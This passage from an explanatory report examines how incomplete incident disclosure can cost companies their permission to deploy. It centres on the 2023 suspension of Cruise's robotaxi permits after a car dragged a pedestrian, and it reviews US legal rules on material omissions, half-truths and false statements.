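# Incomplete incident disclosure and the loss of permission to deploy

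## Permission to operate and the reports it rests on

In many industries, a company needs a public authority's approval before it can put a dangerous product into use. An airliner needs a certificate, a pacemaker needs an approval, and in California a driverless car needs a permit. The authority bases its decision largely on evidence that the applicant supplies. It still depends on the company once the product is in use, because the company is usually the first to learn that something has gone wrong and often the only one to hold the records. Regulators therefore require companies to report incidents, which are serious events in which a product caused harm or did something its operator had not authorised. Disclosure is incomplete when such a report leaves out a material fact, meaning one that could influence the recipient's decision. Some companies have lost their permission to operate after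 a serious failure partly because their disclosure was incomplete.

### Forms of permission

Permission to deploy means any permit, licence, certificate, approval or standing consent required to operate or sell a product. American federal law has a similarly broad definition of "license". In the National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs how federal agencies act, the term includes a permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter, membership, statutory exemption "or other form of permission".

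Requirements for applicants vary a good deal. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires robotaxi companies to test with a safety driver, then without one, before they apply to deploy commercially. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a maker of ordinary-sized vehicles must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase and prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The permit covers particular vehicles, places, road types and hours. A company must apply again to add a city or raise its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour.

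For the riskiest class of medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants premarket approval to a single product once the maker has shown a "reasonable assurance" that it is safe and effective. Many other products, such as kettles, need no permission, and an authority that wants one off the shelves must find a legal power to remove it.

### How a company loses it

A suspension normally withdraws permission until the company meets stated conditions, while a revocation ends the permission and requires the company to apply again. The deployment rules that the California DMV adopted in April 2026 treat the two more alike. Under either order, the company must stop deployment and describe how it has addressed the deficiencies that led to the order, and the department then lifts it. The rules also provide for a milder step called an operational restriction, which can reduce the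 fleet size, operating area or hours, or require a human in the vehicle again.

In aviation, a grounding order stops an aircraft type or one operator's fleet from flying, sometimes while the underlying certificate stays in force. A court can order a manufacturer to stop selling a product, which has the same commercial effect as a revocation even though no agency has changed the approval. Companies can also give up permission themselves. California's rules let them surrender a permit, and a firm that expects an order may prefer to withdraw its product first. Either step leaves a less detailed public record because no authority has had to write down its reasons.

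A regulator's procedures affect how much it must know before it acts. The DMV normally gives 30 days' written notice before it suspends a deployment permit. In listed cases it may suspend the permit immediately. The company can then request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the request does not halt the suspension. The FDA's process is slower. The eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of a PMA* requires the agency to offer an informal hearing before it withdraws a premarket approval (PMA), and to state each ground for the withdrawal in any order that follows.

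Most AI models are released without a licence, so one question for AI is what serves as a permit. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 includes a sentence, quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), that rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing of new models. A commentary in Just Security argued that the administration could not have imposed licensing without a statute anyway. Yet in the same month the government used export-control law to take an already released Anthropic model off the market, which Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the worst version of a licensing regime. Under government pressure, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to customers whom federal officials had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The order's "voluntary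 framework" for the most capable models was reportedly final by early August, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* judged it voluntary in name only. In October the government had still not published the framework, so even which models it covers was unclear, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*. Separate laws require some AI developers to report incidents, but a duty to report is different from a permit that an authority can revoke.

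### From incident to decision

Several steps separate an incident from a regulator's decision. Someone in the company has to notice the event. Staff then work out what happened and write an internal account, which the company uses to draft its report. The regulator reads the report, asks questions and decides. Facts can be lost at every step, and most of these losses can happen without anyone being dishonest.

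The share of incidents that goes unreported is hard to measure because outsiders seldom have a full list of incidents to compare with the reports. American hospitals are an exception. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) examined the care of 770 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, who left hospital in October 2018, and found 299 harm events among them. The inspectors asked the hospitals about 266 of these events. According to the Advisory Board's (2025) summary of the answers, 49% of the events had never entered the hospital's own reporting or surveillance systems, and it was unclear whether another 16% had.

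Hospitals missed these events mainly because of how they defined harm. In 46% of the missed cases, staff had not regarded the event as harm, and HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* traced much of the shortfall to the hospitals' own narrow definitions. Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

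The hospitals' internal accounts were also weak. Hospitals had captured 94 of the events, and the inspectors had enough information on 48 of them to see what followed. Staff had investigated 17. When nobody investigates an event, the files record its outcome but not its cause, so a report based on those files cannot explain why it happened.

Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside body, and HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that they had reported 5. They voluntarily reported another 7 that no rule covered, so 12 of the 266 harm events are known to have reached anyone outside the hospitals. Fifteen cases are too few to support a precise rate, and a hospital differs from a company whose whole business depends on one permit. But the reports clearly left out most of the harm events, and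 a regulator who saw only those reports could not have estimated how many were missing.

The regulator's questions are supposed to make up for gaps in the report. In California, a company sends the DMV the same crash report that it owes the federal road-safety agency. The DMV gets video, sensor readings, and the software's braking and steering commands only if it asks for them. It can send a Preliminary Information Notice for a quick first answer and a Request for Information for a fuller one. Either may ask for every incident of the same type, the contributing factors, the software version and any remedy. These powers are broad, but an official has to suspect something to use them well. An official who has read that a car struck an object and stopped has little reason to ask for footage of what it did next.

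The company holds the data. California requires each autonomous vehicle to carry a recorder that stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, in a form that can't be overwritten, and the data must be kept for three years. The rules set no such minimum for the seconds after impact, which mattered most in the suspension of the robotaxi company Cruise. Passers-by and police see a vehicle only from outside, so they can't tell what its software detected or why it moved. Even a regulator who has the logs may need the company's engineers to explain them.

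Some evidence comes from sources other than the company. The DMV may open an inquiry after a credible report from another agency, from a member of the public or on a public platform. Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue notices for traffic violations by autonomous vehicles. But these notices can still reach the DMV through the company. When an officer stops a car with nobody in it, the officer leaves the notice inside, and the company must forward it to the DMV, normally within 72 hours.

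### Three audiences for a disclosure

A company may disclose an incident to the regulator, to the people affected or to the public, and being candid with one of them does not mean it has been candid with the others. The regulator needs enough detail to decide whether the product may stay in use, including raw data that would mean little to anyone else. Much of that detail may consist of trade secrets or patients' health information, so a company can have good reasons to give it to officials and leave it out of a press release.

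People who were hurt, or who own or depend on the product, need to know what happened and what to do now, but they are often told last. OR Manager (2025) reports that hospitals told the affected patients about only a third of the harm events in the inspector general's study, and that such disclosure is good practice but not a legal duty. California requires a manufacturer that loses its permit to tell the owners of affected vehicles and explain why, but this notice comes after the decision and concerns the permit more than the incident.

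The public has the weakest claim to detail, but it often learns of an incident first, from a bystander's video or a journalist. Formal publication tends to come last. For example, when the FDA withdraws approval of a device, it announces this in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and puts a detailed summary of the safety information on public display. Until then, a company's own statement may be all the public has. A company cannot make up for an incomplete report to the regulator with an accurate public statement, or excuse a misleading press release by having reported fully, though the regulator may consider the press release outside its responsibility.

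### Safety grounds and candour grounds

A regulator that withdraws permission to operate has to give a reason. It may cite safety, because the product is dangerous (a car fails to detect pedestrians, or an implant breaks), or candour, because the company withheld or misstated information. Either ground can exist without the other. A manufacturer may report a defect in full and still lose its permit because the defect is dangerous, and a manufacturer of a safe product may mislead the regulator about its testing.

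Under California's deployment rules, the DMV may suspend or revoke a permit with 30 days' notice if a vehicle poses an unreasonable risk, or if the company submitted "incorrect or misleading information" or failed to answer a request for information in the time and manner specified. The DMV may act immediately if there is an imminent hazard, which means a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish, or if the company misrepresented any information related to the safety of the driving system. A company can therefore lose its permit the same day for a misstatement about safety, but gets a month's notice for an ordinary unreasonable risk. The misrepresentation ground predates 2026 and appears in the earlier version of the rule, in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*. The rules for test vehicles are milder. In the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of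 Autonomous Vehicles*, an unanswered request is a ground for suspension, but a misleading submission is not listed separately, and only an imminent hazard triggers immediate action.

Congress took the opposite approach for medical devices. The device statute, as GovInfo publishes it, requires the FDA to withdraw an approval if it finds the device unsafe, if the application contained "an untrue statement of a material fact", or if the company repeatedly or deliberately failed to make required reports. Temporary suspension is faster, but the FDA can use it only where continued distribution would probably cause serious harm or death, so a false statement or missing report is not enough by itself.

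Rules also differ in how directly they cover omissions. The FDA's rule for devices that treat rare conditions covers both untrue statements in an application and omissions from later reports. Under the eCFR's *Denial of approval or withdrawal of approval of an HDE* (a humanitarian device exemption), the agency may withdraw approval if the application or a report "omits material information". Ordinary premarket approval has no equally direct provision, so the FDA would have to rely on another ground, such as a breach of a condition it had attached to the approval.

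Federal law makes a similar distinction for licences in general. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before it starts proceedings to withdraw the licence, unless the holder acted wilfully or public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. This corresponds only roughly to the distinction between candour and safety, since a company can break a rule wilfully and openly.

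Orders often cite both an unsafe product and misleading reports. When the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023, it found that the vehicles were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information, according to Auto Dealer Today's *California DMV Suspends Cruise Permits* (2023). Such an order does not establish which finding mattered more, or whether either would have been enough alone. The grounds also overlap, because an official who catches one misleading report has reason to doubt the rest of the evidence that the product is safe. The weight of each has to be argued from the documents, based on whether the regulator acted on learning of the incident or only on learning what the company had left out, and whether it required a repaired product or a corrected account before the company could return.

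## The suspension of Cruise's robotaxi permits in California

Cruise was a San Francisco robotaxi company, about 79% owned by General Motors (GM). To carry paying passengers without a driver, it needed a driverless permit from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and an authorisation from the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services. The commission's *Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC's Expanded Service* (2023) widened that authorisation on 10 August 2023. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck that had its lights and siren on. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), by the safety engineer Philip Koopman, reports that the DMV then limited the number of cars the company could run. On 24 October, the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits. It cited the behaviour of a Cruise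 car in a collision on 2 October and what the company had left out when it described that collision to officials.

Most of the public evidence about what happened inside the company comes from a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM hired the day after the suspension. Cruise (2024) filed the report with the commission, with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

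### The collision and the second movement

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light on Market Street in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She had passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane when the Nissan hit her at nearly 22 miles per hour and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car struck her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped.

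The robotaxi paused for less than a tenth of a second, then pulled forward again. It reached 7.7 miles per hour and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet before stopping with a rear wheel on her legs. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise repeatedly pointed out that the Nissan's driver was to blame for the first impact, but that driver had no part in the robotaxi's second movement.

Exponent traced the second movement to a mistake about where the car had been hit. The laser sensors had almost no view of the woman at the moment of impact, and the software registered a side collision instead of a frontal one. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop and stay in place after a frontal collision, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. It was already in that lane, but an error in its map had mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software kept looking for a place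 to stop. Exponent thought that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting the woman, but that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without checking.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) used Exponent's measurements but judged the design more harshly. The car had accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while the woman was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. It lost track of her after the Nissan hit her. In Koopman's view, the car could still have avoided her if it had braked the instant she came back into its lane. He also criticised Cruise for letting a car move after such a collision without waiting for a remote operator.

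### What the company knew by the next morning

People working for Cruise had evidence of the dragging almost at once. Contractors working as remote operators in Arizona connected to the car within seconds. One later described hearing bumps, and another recalled that the car was already pulling over. A contractor at the scene saw blood and skin on the road two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped, and took more than 100 photographs and videos. These reached the company's incident database at 2:23 a.m. Still, Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee understood that night what had happened. The company did not interview the remote operators until 10 October.

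Cruise executives were busy with the news coverage. The first reports and a fire department statement described a woman trapped under a driverless car and did not mention the Nissan. Cruise had a 14-second video of the Nissan hitting her, and senior staff, who felt "under siege", wanted the public to know about it. The company posted a statement about the hit-and-run driver at 12:53 a.m. Its press officers also drafted a line for reporters saying that the Cruise car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", which they did not yet know was false.

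By early morning, Cruise's senior leaders knew that the car had dragged the woman. At 3:45 a.m. the director of systems integrity, an engineer who had looked at data from the remote-assistance centre, wrote in the company's emergency chat channel, which had 77 employees in it, that the car might have moved one or two car lengths with the woman underneath. More than 100 people attended a crisis meeting at 6:00, which discussed the dragging, and at 6:25 the chief operating officer told six other senior leaders, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt. Three minutes later staff received a link to a 45-second recording from nine of the car's cameras that showed the dragging, which Quinn Emanuel calls the "Full Video". The recording had been ready since 2:14, but the system did not alert anyone until it had finished uploading the rest of the car's data.

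The senior leadership discussed at 6:45 whether to correct the public statement, and left it unchanged. One participant recalled them reasoning that Cruise would lose credibility if it edited a statement it had already agreed on. Another employee wrote that the leaders leaned towards not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner". Press officers kept giving out the "complete stop" line well into the afternoon, and several news organisations published it. They also kept showing reporters a 21-second video that left out the second movement. When a *Forbes* reporter asked about the dragging on 5 October, Cruise decided not to answer, and the magazine published what appears to be the first public account of it the next day. Cruise stopped using the false line only on 13 October, after one of its lawyers objected.

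At midday on 3 October the engineers presented a graph of the car's movements to the crisis team and then to the senior leadership. They asked whether Cruise should ground its fleet until it had a quick software fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet, and Vogt reportedly called the event an "edge case". The company closed its crisis channel that evening.

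### The briefings of 3 October

Cruise spoke to five groups of officials that day. In the meetings, it planned to describe the collision, play the full video and wait for questions. Staff called this letting the video speak for itself. The table below follows Quinn Emanuel's reconstruction.

| Time | Officials | What they saw | Who raised the dragging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | Mayor's office | Full video, twice, with connection problems | Nobody |
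| 10:30 a.m. | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | A video that kept failing; Cruise sent a full copy at 1:40 p.m. | Nobody |
| 11:30 a.m. | DMV and highway patrol | Disputed | Nobody |
| About 12:30 p.m. | Public Utilities Commission, by telephone | Nothing | Nobody |
| 3:30 p.m. | City transport agency, police and fire department | Full video, several times, without faults | An official |

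Cruise's preparation for the NHTSA meeting shows that its team knew about the dragging it later omitted. According to notes taken at 9:05 a.m., the deputy general counsel called the dragging the "biggest issue candidly" and said that Cruise would have to explain it. The team prepared an answer in case the agency asked. In the meeting, the engineer's home internet connection kept interrupting the video. At least two participants remembered that he also paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. Afterwards a Cruise lawyer told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car moved again and that NHTSA would probably have questions once it had the complete recording. Cruise uploaded the recording after the agency sent it a link, but did not explain what to look for.

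The DMV depended more on its briefing, because Cruise did not file a formal crash report with the department about the collision. Cruise believed the department's crash-report form applied only to test vehicles, and this car had been operating under a deployment permit. At 8:28 a.m. Cruise's head of government affairs emailed the DMV's director a summary that did not mention the dragging. The director then came to Cruise's offices for the 11:30 meeting, which eight officials from the DMV and the highway patrol joined remotely. The same engineer described the collision and played a video. Two Cruise participants recalled that he mentioned a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a safe stop after something has gone wrong, but officials were unlikely to infer from that phrase that the car had dragged a woman along the road.

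Accounts of the telephone call to the commission also differ. Cruise's representative said that he offered to show the full video and that the analyst declined, and two internal messages from later in October support his account. The analyst denied in a sworn declaration that the representative had made the offer. In both accounts, the representative did not mention the dragging.

Only the city's officials saw a clean recording, and they noticed the second movement immediately. One of them asked whether the car was moving with the woman beneath it, and Cruise's staff said yes. Two of the four Cruise employees in the meeting had never seen the full video, and for one of them, seeing the car start again was like a "jolt of lightning". The city's officials, however, had no power over Cruise's permits.

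### Two accounts of the DMV meeting

In its suspension order, the DMV wrote that the footage Cruise showed it "ended with the AV's initial stop following the hard-braking maneuver" and that Cruise had not disclosed any later movement. The DMV had learned of the later movement from another government agency. Cruise's staff maintained that they had played the full video, or tried to, and that the DMV had overlooked the end.

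Some evidence supports Cruise's claim that it showed the DMV the full video. All but one of its participants said it had, and according to notes from the meeting, the engineer showed the video a couple of times. He apologised to a colleague for "bandwidth issues" as soon as the meeting ended. On 13 October Cruise showed the DMV a different recording, made from six cameras, and an official reportedly objected that it was not the video they had seen and asked for the nine-camera view. This suggests the department had seen at least the beginning of the full video. According to a Cruise employee's message of 16 October, a DMV official said he believed the company about which video it had shown, but complained that it had not gone over the end in detail.

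Other evidence favours the DMV. One Cruise employee who attended remembered the meeting as the DMV did. The agenda linked to a 12-second clip, not the full video, and a forensic examination of the engineer's computer could not establish which file he had played. If city officials and a Cruise employee new to the footage noticed the second movement on a clean recording at the city meeting, it is hard to believe that the DMV director and eight other officials all missed it. A frozen picture is a simpler explanation than the one some Cruise participants gave, that the officials had looked away in shock.

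Both accounts can be largely true, because Cruise may have started the full video without the DMV ever seeing how it ended. Quinn Emanuel thought this likely, but called the dispute "beside the point" because Cruise indisputably never told the DMV that its car had dragged the woman.

### Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent

The law firm examined more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators and a misunderstanding of a regulated company's obligations to them. Its main argument against a cover-up was that Cruise gave the full video to NHTSA and showed it to the city on the same day. A company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would have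 had little reason to show it to other agencies that might tell the DMV, as one of them did.

This argument is stronger for the planning of the briefings than for what followed. One employee reported hearing that a colleague in the DMV meeting had said "we dodged a bullet", and another recalled a colleague's remark that they were lucky the officials had not picked up on the dragging. Quinn Emanuel replied that relief afterwards does not prove earlier intent to deceive. That is fair, but if these second-hand accounts are right, some employees knew the DMV had missed the most serious fact about the incident, and nobody called to correct it. By 12:40 p.m. senior leadership also had the engineers' full analysis.

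On 10 October the DMV had to request footage from nine cameras, running from a minute before the collision until the police told the remote operator to disable the car. It set a deadline of midnight, which Cruise let pass because it wanted to present the footage in a meeting first. The recording Cruise brought on 13 October left out the lower front cameras, which showed the impact and the car's second movement most clearly. Cruise uploaded the full video later that day, ten days after sending it to NHTSA. At a meeting on 16 October, officials accused Cruise of misleading them, and one from the highway patrol said the company had an "affirmative duty" to tell them things they had not asked about.

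The review also has limits that bear on the question of intent. Cruise and GM were the firm's clients. Its lawyers interviewed no regulators, so the DMV's side appears only in the order and in what Cruise employees remembered or wrote down. The two remote operators who had described the car's movement did not speak to the lawyers, nor did four contractors who had been at the scene. The database showed who had opened the incident file but not who had looked at the photographs in it. The review also did not cover the safety of the cars. Koopman recommended treating both the legal and the engineering reports as the most favourable picture that Cruise could present. Even so, the legal report reproduces many messages that embarrassed Cruise, and its account of who knew what, and when, looks reliable, though its opinion on what people intended deserves more caution.

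Cruise accepted the firm's conclusions and said that it had breached the trust of regulators, the media and the public.

### The four grounds of the order

The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds, two for each permit. The DMV suspended the deployment permit on the grounds that the vehicles were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

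The suspension of the driverless testing permit was more complicated because the car in the collision had not been a test car. The DMV reasoned that Cruise's test cars might respond to a pedestrian just as badly, and invoked another safety ground, a rule that requires immediate suspension where the safety of people on the road demands it. The fourth rule covers "any act or omission" by a manufacturer that makes its testing an unreasonable risk to the public. The omission that the DMV cited was Cruise's silence on 3 October about the second movement. According to the order, that silence hindered the department's ability to evaluate the cars and so put the public at risk. The DMV justified this ground in terms of safety, but in substance it concerns candour.

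The order took effect immediately and had no end date. To get the permits back, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies behind the suspension. The DMV sent it eight requests. Five concerned the safety of the cars: the cause of the incident, evidence that any changes worked, revised safety procedures, updated training, and an analysis of whether the second movement posed an unreasonable risk. Two required Cruise to explain why it had not shared complete and unedited data at first, and what it had changed so that it would do so in future. The last was for everything the company had given NHTSA. Neither repairing the software nor correcting its account would therefore have been enough on its own to end the suspension.

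### Whether safety alone would have been enough

In his shorter paper, Koopman wrote that the suspension was arguably a response to the DMV's feeling that Cruise had duped it, more than to the facts of the collision. The timing gives this some support, since the department had the full video by 13 October but let Cruise's driverless cars keep operating for another 11 days. Its meeting with Cruise on 16 October was largely about what the company had shown and said, though officials also asked why the car had moved. On 23 October a political consultant told Cruise that, according to someone in the governor's office, the DMV was angry because it did not believe it had seen the full video. This account is third-hand, but it fits what Cruise's own staff had reported a week earlier. After the collision with the fire truck in August, the DMV had restricted the size of the fleet without suspending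 the permits.

There is also a substantial case that the DMV acted over safety. The whole fleet used the faulty software, and the dragging could have been worse. Cruise's cars were programmed to travel up to 100 feet to find a place to pull over, and this one stopped early only because a wheel was slipping. Cruise's own engineers had asked on the first day whether to ground the fleet. The DMV also left in force Cruise's third permit, which allowed testing with a safety driver. A safety driver could stop a car from dragging someone but could not make the company's reports more honest, so this choice suggests that the danger of the driverless cars was a real concern and not a pretext. On the day of the order, Cruise's chief legal officer told a colleague that the department's main concern was the car's failure to recognise a person underneath it, followed by the failure to emphasise the car's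 second movement.

Eleven days is a short time for the DMV to work out why a car moved, especially when Cruise had been slow to supply the footage. If Cruise had explained everything on 3 October, the DMV might well have restricted the fleet again or stopped it until Cruise had repaired the software. An open-ended suspension that also required Cruise to account for its dealings with officials seems less likely. The danger of the cars could have justified some action by itself, and the omission probably made that action faster and more severe, though the order does not prove this.

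### Penalties for the omissions

The DMV's order also stopped Cruise's passenger service, because the Public Utilities Commission's authorisation depended on the DMV permit. Within days Cruise paused driverless operations in every city, and on 2 November it filed a recall of 950 cars. It told NHTSA it had developed a software update that would have kept the car stationary after the collision.

The California Public Utilities Commission then opened its own case. Its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023) alleged that the company had withheld a full account for 15 days, until it supplied the video on 19 October. Even then, Cruise's written answers said that the car had tried to pull out of its lane but did not say that it had dragged anyone. The commission also objected to a blog post in which Cruise claimed to have "proactively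 shared information" with regulators. Under the commission's rules, leaving out an essential fact can be a violation without proof that anyone meant to deceive.

Cruise offered $75,000 to settle. In a later ruling, an administrative law judge at the California Public Utilities Commission asked why Cruise should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days, and Cruise raised its offer to that amount. The commission approved the settlement on 20 June 2024 (Chiem, 2024). Cruise also agreed to report more data on collisions. The sum, which Claims Journal (2024) described as the maximum penalty allowed, was the maximum under the provision the judge had used to calculate it. The commission's original order had also cited another provision, with penalties of up to $100,000 per offence. The regulators rejected calls for an independent investigation (SFist, 2024).

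NHTSA's case concerned written reports. Companies must report a crash to the agency within a day of learning of it and file an update on the tenth day, and the agency asks for a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" on its form. Cruise filed its first report at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October without mentioning the dragging. The draft was written by a paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging, and Quinn Emanuel criticised the lack of supervision. But Koopman pointed out that the deputy general counsel and the communications director had both approved the text. The deputy general counsel had called the dragging the biggest issue that morning. In the second report, Cruise stated that there were no updates. It first described the dragging in a report of 3 November, after GM had pressed it to do so and despite the doubts of one of its lawyers.

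In NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which the agency signed on 26 September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The company had reviewed its earlier reports and added necessary details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. For two years, which NHTSA could extend by one, Cruise had to meet with the agency every quarter and report regularly on its mileage, software updates, traffic violations and safety measures. The California DMV had only suspended Cruise's permits, although Fortune (2024) reported that the state had revoked its licence.

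The same federal report led to a criminal charge. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, describes a deferred prosecution agreement from November 2024. Under the agreement, prosecutors do not pursue the charge as long as Cruise keeps to the terms. Cruise accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it annually for three years. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for cooperating, publishing the Quinn Emanuel report and parting with the employees responsible.

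This admission is in tension with Quinn Emanuel's finding that no one had been shown to intend deception, though the two do not strictly contradict each other. Cruise's summary limited the finding to the oral briefings, whereas the charge concerned the written report, and a company may accept a charge to avoid a trial. But after November 2024, Cruise could no longer attribute the whole affair to a bad internet connection. Prosecutors treated the omission from the written report as a crime even though NHTSA had received the full video about an hour before the report arrived.

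The three public penalties totaled just over $2.1 million, all for what Cruise had failed to report or had misrepresented, not for the collision. They were small next to the settlement with the injured woman, which Koopman put at a reported $8 million to $12 million. Vogt left the company, as did the chief product officer and the head of communications. In December 2023, nine others left, including leaders from the legal, government affairs and safety teams, and Cruise cut its workforce by 24%.

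In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and did not blame the suspension. By then Cruise had been without its driverless permits in California for more than 13 months, while its rival Waymo had continued to carry passengers in San Francisco.

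## What makes an incident report incomplete

Cruise did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian in a briefing, a telephone call or a written report, and three authorities took action against it, each under different rules. A company can keep a regulator uninformed in several ways, and the law treats some differently from others.

### Seven ways a report can fail

Suppose that the safety bar on a fairground ride opens during a run, and a rider falls out and breaks an arm. The operator needs a permit from an inspector, who can close the ride. A week earlier, the bar had also opened during an empty test run. The operator could fail to inform the inspector in any of these ways:

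| Failure | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| Silence | Files no report |
| Omission | Describes the accident accurately but leaves out the test run |
| Half-truth | Writes that the ride passed its April inspection, which is true, but not that the bar has opened in a test since |
| False statement | Writes that the bar had never opened before |
| Failure to correct | Learns of the test run after filing the report and leaves the report as it is |
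| Lateness | Reports everything a month later, when thousands more people have been on the ride |
| Wrong recipient | Promptly tells the fire department everything, but the fire department cannot close the ride |

An omission and a half-truth can leave out the same fact, but a half-truth also includes a statement that is misleading without that fact. The sentence about the April inspection is a half-truth because an inspector who knew of the test run would read it differently. If the report contained nothing about the ride's earlier condition, leaving out the test run would be an omission. The difference is small in practice, since an inspector who reads of no earlier failure will probably assume there was none.

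A report that arrives after the inspector has made a decision cannot inform that decision, so some rules set both a deadline and a recipient. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors. Its rule *§ 50.9 Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987) requires a licence holder that identifies information with significant implications for public safety to notify the administrator of the appropriate regional office within two working days.

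A company can leave out only what it knows, but its employees don't all know the same things. At Cruise, the paralegal who drafted the first federal report said he had not known about the dragging. It is sensible to judge a report against what the people handling the incident collectively knew. Otherwise, a company could have someone uninformed write the report, and it would count as complete.

### Which facts are material

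A report is incomplete only if it omits a material fact. The Justice Department's *Criminal Tax Manual*, whose chapter on false statements draws on cases from many agencies, gives the test that American courts apply. A falsehood or concealment is material if it "had a natural tendency to influence, or was capable of influencing" the body making the decision. A court establishes what the person stated and what decision the agency was trying to make, then asks whether the statement could have affected that decision. Materiality therefore depends on the decision. The injured rider's height matters little if the inspector is deciding whether the safety bar locks properly, but it matters a great deal if the inspector is reviewing the ride's height limit.

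A false statement can be material even if the agency didn't rely on it, believe it or read it. In one tax case, the defendant argued that the amounts on his false forms were too ludicrous for any official to believe. The court replied that such large amounts were more likely to attract attention. In another case, false tax entries were material even though the government had already begun its own investigation. By the same reasoning, a company can't excuse an omission by arguing that the regulator would have reached the same decision anyway.

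This low threshold suits a law against lying, because nobody needs to lie. It works less well as a guide to what a company should report, since almost any detail of a serious accident might influence someone. The NRC also grades omissions by what it would probably have done with the missing information. Wright's *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy*, the draft that the commission's chairman approved, ranks a case as most serious when the information would have led the agency to suspend an activity or take other immediate action. Less serious cases involve facts that would have made the agency reconsider a position or open a substantial further inquiry. The lowest level includes a missing report that would only have widened the next routine inspection. The NRC (2026) put its revised policy into effect in February.

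### False statements and concealment

The main federal law on lying to the government is 18 U.S.C. 1001, which carries up to five years in prison. It covers false statements, false documents and the concealment of a material fact "by any trick, scheme, or device". The statement can be oral and unsworn. A false statement to a state agency can also count if the agency receives federal funds or is subject to federal supervision.

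Prosecutors have to prove more for concealment than for a false statement. According to the Justice Department, a false statement can be a crime even if no law required the person to make any statement. To convict someone of concealment, prosecutors must show that the person had a legal duty to disclose the fact. That duty usually comes from a statute, a regulation or a government form. If the fairground inspector were a federal official, the operator who wrote that the bar had never opened before could be guilty whatever the form asked, but the operator who left out the test run could be guilty only if some rule or form required that information.

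Perjury law and fraud law treat half-truths differently. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a witness does not commit perjury by giving a literally true answer that misleads, because the questioner can ask again. Appeals courts have extended this defence to section 1001, though they apply it narrowly. The Supreme Court also noted that the law of fraud is stricter, since people who commit fraud usually choose and arrange the facts themselves. People who write incident reports also choose which facts to include and how to arrange them.

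A more recent case concerned a neighbouring statute, section 1014, which covers false statements meant to influence certain financial institutions and agencies. Patrick Thompson, a former Chicago alderman, had taken out three loans totalling $219,000. When his bank failed, he told federal officials that he had borrowed $110,000 and did not mention the rest (The Federal Docket's *Thompson v. United States*, 2025). The Supreme Court held unanimously that section 1014 does not cover statements that are misleading but true. Chief Justice Roberts stressed that the statute uses only the word "false" (the ABA Journal's *Merely misleading statements aren't illegal under false statements law, Supreme Court says*). The justices did not decide whether Thompson's statement was false, and Justice Alito wrote separately that this depends on context (Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update Thompson v. United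 States*).

The ruling applied only to section 1014. Section 1001 is broader and also covers "fraudulent" statements and concealment, so a half-truth in an incident report could still be a crime. But a carefully worded half-truth is hard to prosecute, so a regulator that wants candid reports would be unwise to depend on criminal law.

### Why a permit regime needs more than securities law

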